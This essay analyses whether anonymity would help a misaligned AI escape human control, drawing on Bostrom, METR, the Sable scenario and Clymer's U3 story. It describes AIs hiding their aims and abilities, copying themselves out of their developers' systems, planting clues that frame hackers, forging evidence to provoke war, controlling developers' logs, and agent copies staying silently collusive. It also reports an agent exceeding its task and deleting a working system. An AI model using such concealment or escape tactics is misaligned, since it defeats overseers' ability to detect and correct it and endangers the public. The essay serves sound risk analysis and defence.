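In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that becomes the main force behind its own improvement. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the book, describes a covert preparation phase that follows, in which the AI works out a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it needs to. The AI then carries out the plan openly. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a chapter summary on the blog Productivity Readers, the AI hides its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down, and stops hiding them once it is capable enough that it no longer has to.

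Bostrom's AI mainly conceals its aims. Its programmers know that it exists and where it runs, so attribution matters only if somebody notices something the AI has done elsewhere.

In 2024 METR described a different threat, rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves and survive outside anyone's control. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR, such agents would have to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of themselves, and adapt to new security measures. They would need to conceal their machines and income as well as their aims. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares an earlier METR threat model with similar ones from OpenAI and DeepMind, and identifies gaining resources, self-replication and self-improvement as the main abilities in them. Anonymity isn't among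 these, but it could protect all three.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of Sable, a model built by a fictional company called Galvanic. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes several passages from the book. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, but doesn't because the proof would attract attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic's systems and replace the weights of a smaller model with ones Sable has chosen. In these passages, Sable hides an ability and an intrusion from its own developer.

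Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a long period of hiding is necessary. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the story. They could have skipped the expansion by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by the AI safety researcher Clymer, includes human fronts, false suspects and a provoked war. Clymer calls it a worst nightmare and not a prediction. In the story, a model called U3 secretly takes over the computers of its developer, OpenEye, and plants clues that would point to an outside hacker if anyone noticed the takeover. Foreign spies obtain a copy of U3, which escapes onto the internet and earns money through remote jobs, trading and scams. The copy acquires computing power equivalent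 to 10,000 H100s, a type of AI processor, and stays at about that size to avoid attention.

U3 also sets up biotechnology companies with real employees and directors who don't know who they work for. It forges intelligence to convince the US government that China is about to invade Taiwan, and to convince the Chinese government that the United States is about to strike China's AI supply chains. Then it uses a fake military order to start a war. It reveals itself to governments only after a pandemic it caused has killed a fifth of humanity.

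### The argument in five premises

None of these accounts presents the case for anonymity as a formal argument, but together they suggest one:

1. A misaligned AI would at first be too weak to survive a determined human effort to stop it.
2. It could become much stronger by gathering money, computing power and access to other people's systems.
3. Meanwhile, people would either not notice this activity or not learn that the AI was responsible.
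4. People who knew would stop the AI, while people who didn't know would leave it room to grow.
5. Their ignorance would last until the AI was too strong to stop.

If all five premises are true, anonymity could decide the outcome. The war Clymer describes suggests a sixth premise, that blaming a person or a state would also weaken human resistance.

The first premise fits the agents of 2026, which ran on machines that their developers could switch off. It fits U3 less well. Once U3 controls OpenEye's computers, people would need nearly six months to clean them up, and Clymer writes that humanity has already lost before the war begins. U3 expects to win even an open fight, and provokes the war to improve its odds. At that point anonymity makes U3's victory easier but is no longer necessary for it.

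The second premise has some experimental support. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), every model that completed the full sequence of steps was publicly available. But a rogue frontier model would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and might need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware.

Keeping copies running for months is also harder than making one. In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks lasting weeks. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours. If this length doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to two working weeks (80 hours) in about nine months. But a 50% success rate on separate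 tasks would not be enough for an AI that one careless failure could expose.

The third premise is plausible for a limited time. The earlier estimate for a careful AI on private hardware was roughly 8 to 17 months, if it made few intrusions. Bollinger and colleagues expect that investigators could at first trace an escaped agent to the laboratory that built it, but that this would become harder once the agent had its own infrastructure.

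Both halves of the fourth premise are doubtful. People who know who is responsible may fail to act. In Clymer's story, a competing AI correctly accuses U3 of being misaligned, but officials dismiss the warning because OpenEye's competitors would benefit from slowing it down. OpenAI's staff also saw agents scanning the company's research network in June 2026 and let the test continue. People who don't know who is responsible can still do a good deal to stop an intruder.

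### What a few months would buy

The value of delay depends on how fast the AI can grow. Suppose that it starts with ten processors and reinvests everything it earns:

| Time needed to double | Processors after 8 months | Processors after 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,560 | 1.3 million |
| 3 months | 63 | 508 |
| 6 months | 25 | 71 |

Only in the first row would a year of anonymity turn the AI into a serious power, and that AI could hardly keep growing like that unnoticed. Even U3's 10,000 processors would cost about $14.6 million a month to rent, assuming $2 an hour each. The AI would have to get that money from someone and pay it to someone else, and both might keep records.

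Delay also protects some gains better than others:

| Activity | What anonymity protects | What early identification could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Earning or stealing money | Accounts, and customers who think they are dealing with a person | The remaining balance, but not what the AI has already spent |
| Renting computing power | The contract with the host | Everything on that host's machines |
| Gaining access to networks | Little, if the victim has already noticed | Little more than the victim could undo without a name |
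| Copying weights | Copies that nobody has found | Only the copies investigators can locate |

Rented computing power depends most on continued anonymity, because the AI has to keep paying and the host can end the contract at any time. Stolen access depends more on staying undetected. Copying weights needs the least time. In a scenario by Bollinger and colleagues, an AI inside a laboratory requests extra computing power for several weeks and copies itself to outside machines. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are already running. A few weeks are enough in this scenario because the copies don't need to be powerful yet.

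The AI in that scenario also begins with its developer's resources, as does U3, whose outside clusters are small compared with OpenEye's data centres. An AI that its developer trusts can let the developer pay for its growth, but it has to hide its aims.

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI that doesn't age could benefit from being patient and staying hidden. But while it waits, its developer may retrain or replace it, defenders may improve, and other AIs may become stronger. U3 hurries because of its rivals. An AI would gain from decades of hiding only if its position improved faster than everyone else's.

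### When a false suspect is better than none

After a small incident, a misaligned AI would usually do better if nobody investigated than if someone else were blamed. A moderator who deletes strange posts as spam doesn't look for their author, but an innocent suspect has a reason to help investigators find the real culprit. A false suspect becomes useful to the AI when the harm is too serious to dismiss, the suspect could plausibly have caused it, and action against the suspect wouldn't affect the AI.

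The clues U3 plants at OpenEye meet all of these conditions. If the company discovered what U3 had done, it would normally stop trusting the model. But if it believed a hacker had manipulated U3, it might fix the security hole and keep the model running. OpenEye would then have correctly identified the machine and the model but been wrong about who was responsible. The accounts of the 2026 incidents describe invented people and decoy activity, but no model that made its own actions look like the result of a hacker's manipulation.

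U3's biotechnology companies give it a legal identity, laboratories and people to do physical work before anyone suspects a crime. This could be more valuable than misleading an investigation, because some suppliers and banks deal only with identifiable people or companies. But each company leaves contracts and payment records, and has employees who may ask questions.

Provoking a war is the most ambitious use of a false suspect and the least certain to work. Governments have usually responded to cyberattacks with restraint. In Clymer's story, U3 gets around this by faking an order to fire with valid authentication codes, which requires it to already be able to break into military communications. The war also harms U3. Missiles hit data centres in China where copies of U3 had been running, and officials become suspicious enough that the war stops short of a nuclear exchange.

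The sixth premise could also be true without any fighting. RAND's exercise suggested that if the United States falsely suspected China, this could delay cooperation between the two countries against a rogue AI. The delay would help an AI that was still spreading, but would hardly help one that had already lost its machines.

### Stopping an AI without knowing its name

Hugging Face replaced some of the credentials OpenAI's agents had stolen before it knew whose agents they were. A victim can do this on its own network, but copies of an AI may survive elsewhere. If the copies multiply by 1 + r each month and defenders then remove a share q of them, the population changes each month by a factor of

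(1 + r) × (1 − q)

Suppose the copies double every month, so r is 1. If defenders remove 40% of them each month, the population grows by 20% a month, and 1,000 copies become about 3,000 in six months. If defenders remove 60%, the population shrinks by 20% a month, and about 260 copies remain after six months. Defenders could reach 60% without identifying the AI, but identifying it would help because victims would know what to look for and hosts would know which accounts to close.

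Shutting down a server stops the copy of an AI running on it, and this strategy fails only when the AI makes copies faster than defenders remove them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* therefore goes too far when it claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. Slow coordination between victims makes it more likely that defenders will fall behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once a population of copies exists, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

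Another objection is that an AI large enough to be dangerous would produce too much evidence. If each processor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation in a given month, the total monthly risk is about 1% with 100 processors and about 63% with 10,000. The AI can reduce this risk by staying small, as U3 does outside OpenEye, but then it gains less from its anonymity.

Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look for such an AI is in traffic to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers, because only a few cloud companies run the most capable models. An AI could avoid these companies by running a publicly available model on private or hijacked hardware, but it would probably have to accept a weaker model. Their findings come from 14 expert interviews and existing literature, and in June 2026 they knew of no confirmed case on which to test their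 methods.

The interviewed experts also recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires or use great skill for a trivial purpose. The agents in the RubyGems campaign fit this description because they abused a software registry to collect council agendas, yet analysts still looked for a person behind it. An AI can hide its activity among human crime, and the growing number of ordinary AI agents makes hiding easier.

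Copies of one model also share habits, so investigators who catch one may recognise others. This is a serious problem for an AI if nobody else uses its model, but a much smaller one if the model is popular.

A large group of agents can evidently keep quiet without much effort, so the copies of a misaligned AI might not give one another away. Rodriguez (2026), in a video for the research organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that of about 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the events around the Hugging Face attack, only a handful considered telling a human, and none did. The victim noticed the attack despite their silence.

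Since the summer of 2026, investigators have also been more likely to suspect an AI. This weakens the third premise, but less than it may seem, because most AI agents that break into networks are probably directed by people or part of a developer's test. Suppose investigators recognise 2,000 AI-run intrusions in a year, of which misaligned AIs carried out 20. An investigator who always assumed that a person or company was responsible would be right in 99% of cases, but would be wrong about the 20 that mattered most.

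A stronger objection is that a developer can search its own logs, at least while the AI runs on the developer's machines. Such searches settled several of the 2026 cases once somebody thought to run them. U3 avoids this by controlling what OpenEye's staff see, whereas none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read. A developer's logs no longer cover an AI that has moved elsewhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats the actions of rogue copies as attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. This assigns responsibility for the copies, but investigators still have to recognise them.

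### Which plans fail if people identify the AI early

The value of anonymity therefore depends on the AI's plan. In the table, "early" means before the AI has spread widely or gained the means to resist.

| Plan | If people identify the AI early | Role of anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Run a few copies on rented machines | It probably fails, because hosts can close the accounts | Required until the AI has somewhere else to run |
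| Gain strength inside the developer's data centre | It fails if the developer believes the evidence and still controls its systems | Hidden aims are required; anonymity protects only what the AI does elsewhere |
| Spread to hijacked machines in many countries | It may fail if defenders remove copies faster than they multiply | Very useful at first, less so later |
| Provoke a war with forged evidence | It probably fails if both governments believe the warning in time | Required until the fighting starts |
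| Make open threats or offers to governments | It may fail if people act before the AI can carry them out | Useful during preparation, then an obstacle |
| Accept authority that people hand over | Nothing changes, because they already know which AI it is | None |

In the RAND exercise, the AI agents had already begun to take over factories around the world by the time the players learned who was responsible. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, in which case the correct attribution would have come too late. They wanted ways to shut down particular systems and a plan prepared in advance, and they thought the United States had neither.

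Threats and offers work only if governments know who is making them. The podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) discusses an AI that threatens countries with biological weapons or offers technology to those that cooperate. Such an AI would need secrecy while it prepared the weapons, but would have to reveal itself to make the threat.

The last plan in the table does not require the AI to hide its identity. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AI that an institution has legitimately deployed and that gradually exceeds its intended role. Its operators come to find it useful, check its work less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Bollinger and colleagues consider this the more immediate problem because current systems already have the abilities it requires. They give a small example of an agent going beyond its task. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's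 cloud company AWS was supposed to fix a routine bug but instead deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage. Better attribution would not prevent such cases, because the institution already knows which AI it is using and has to decide how much authority to give it.
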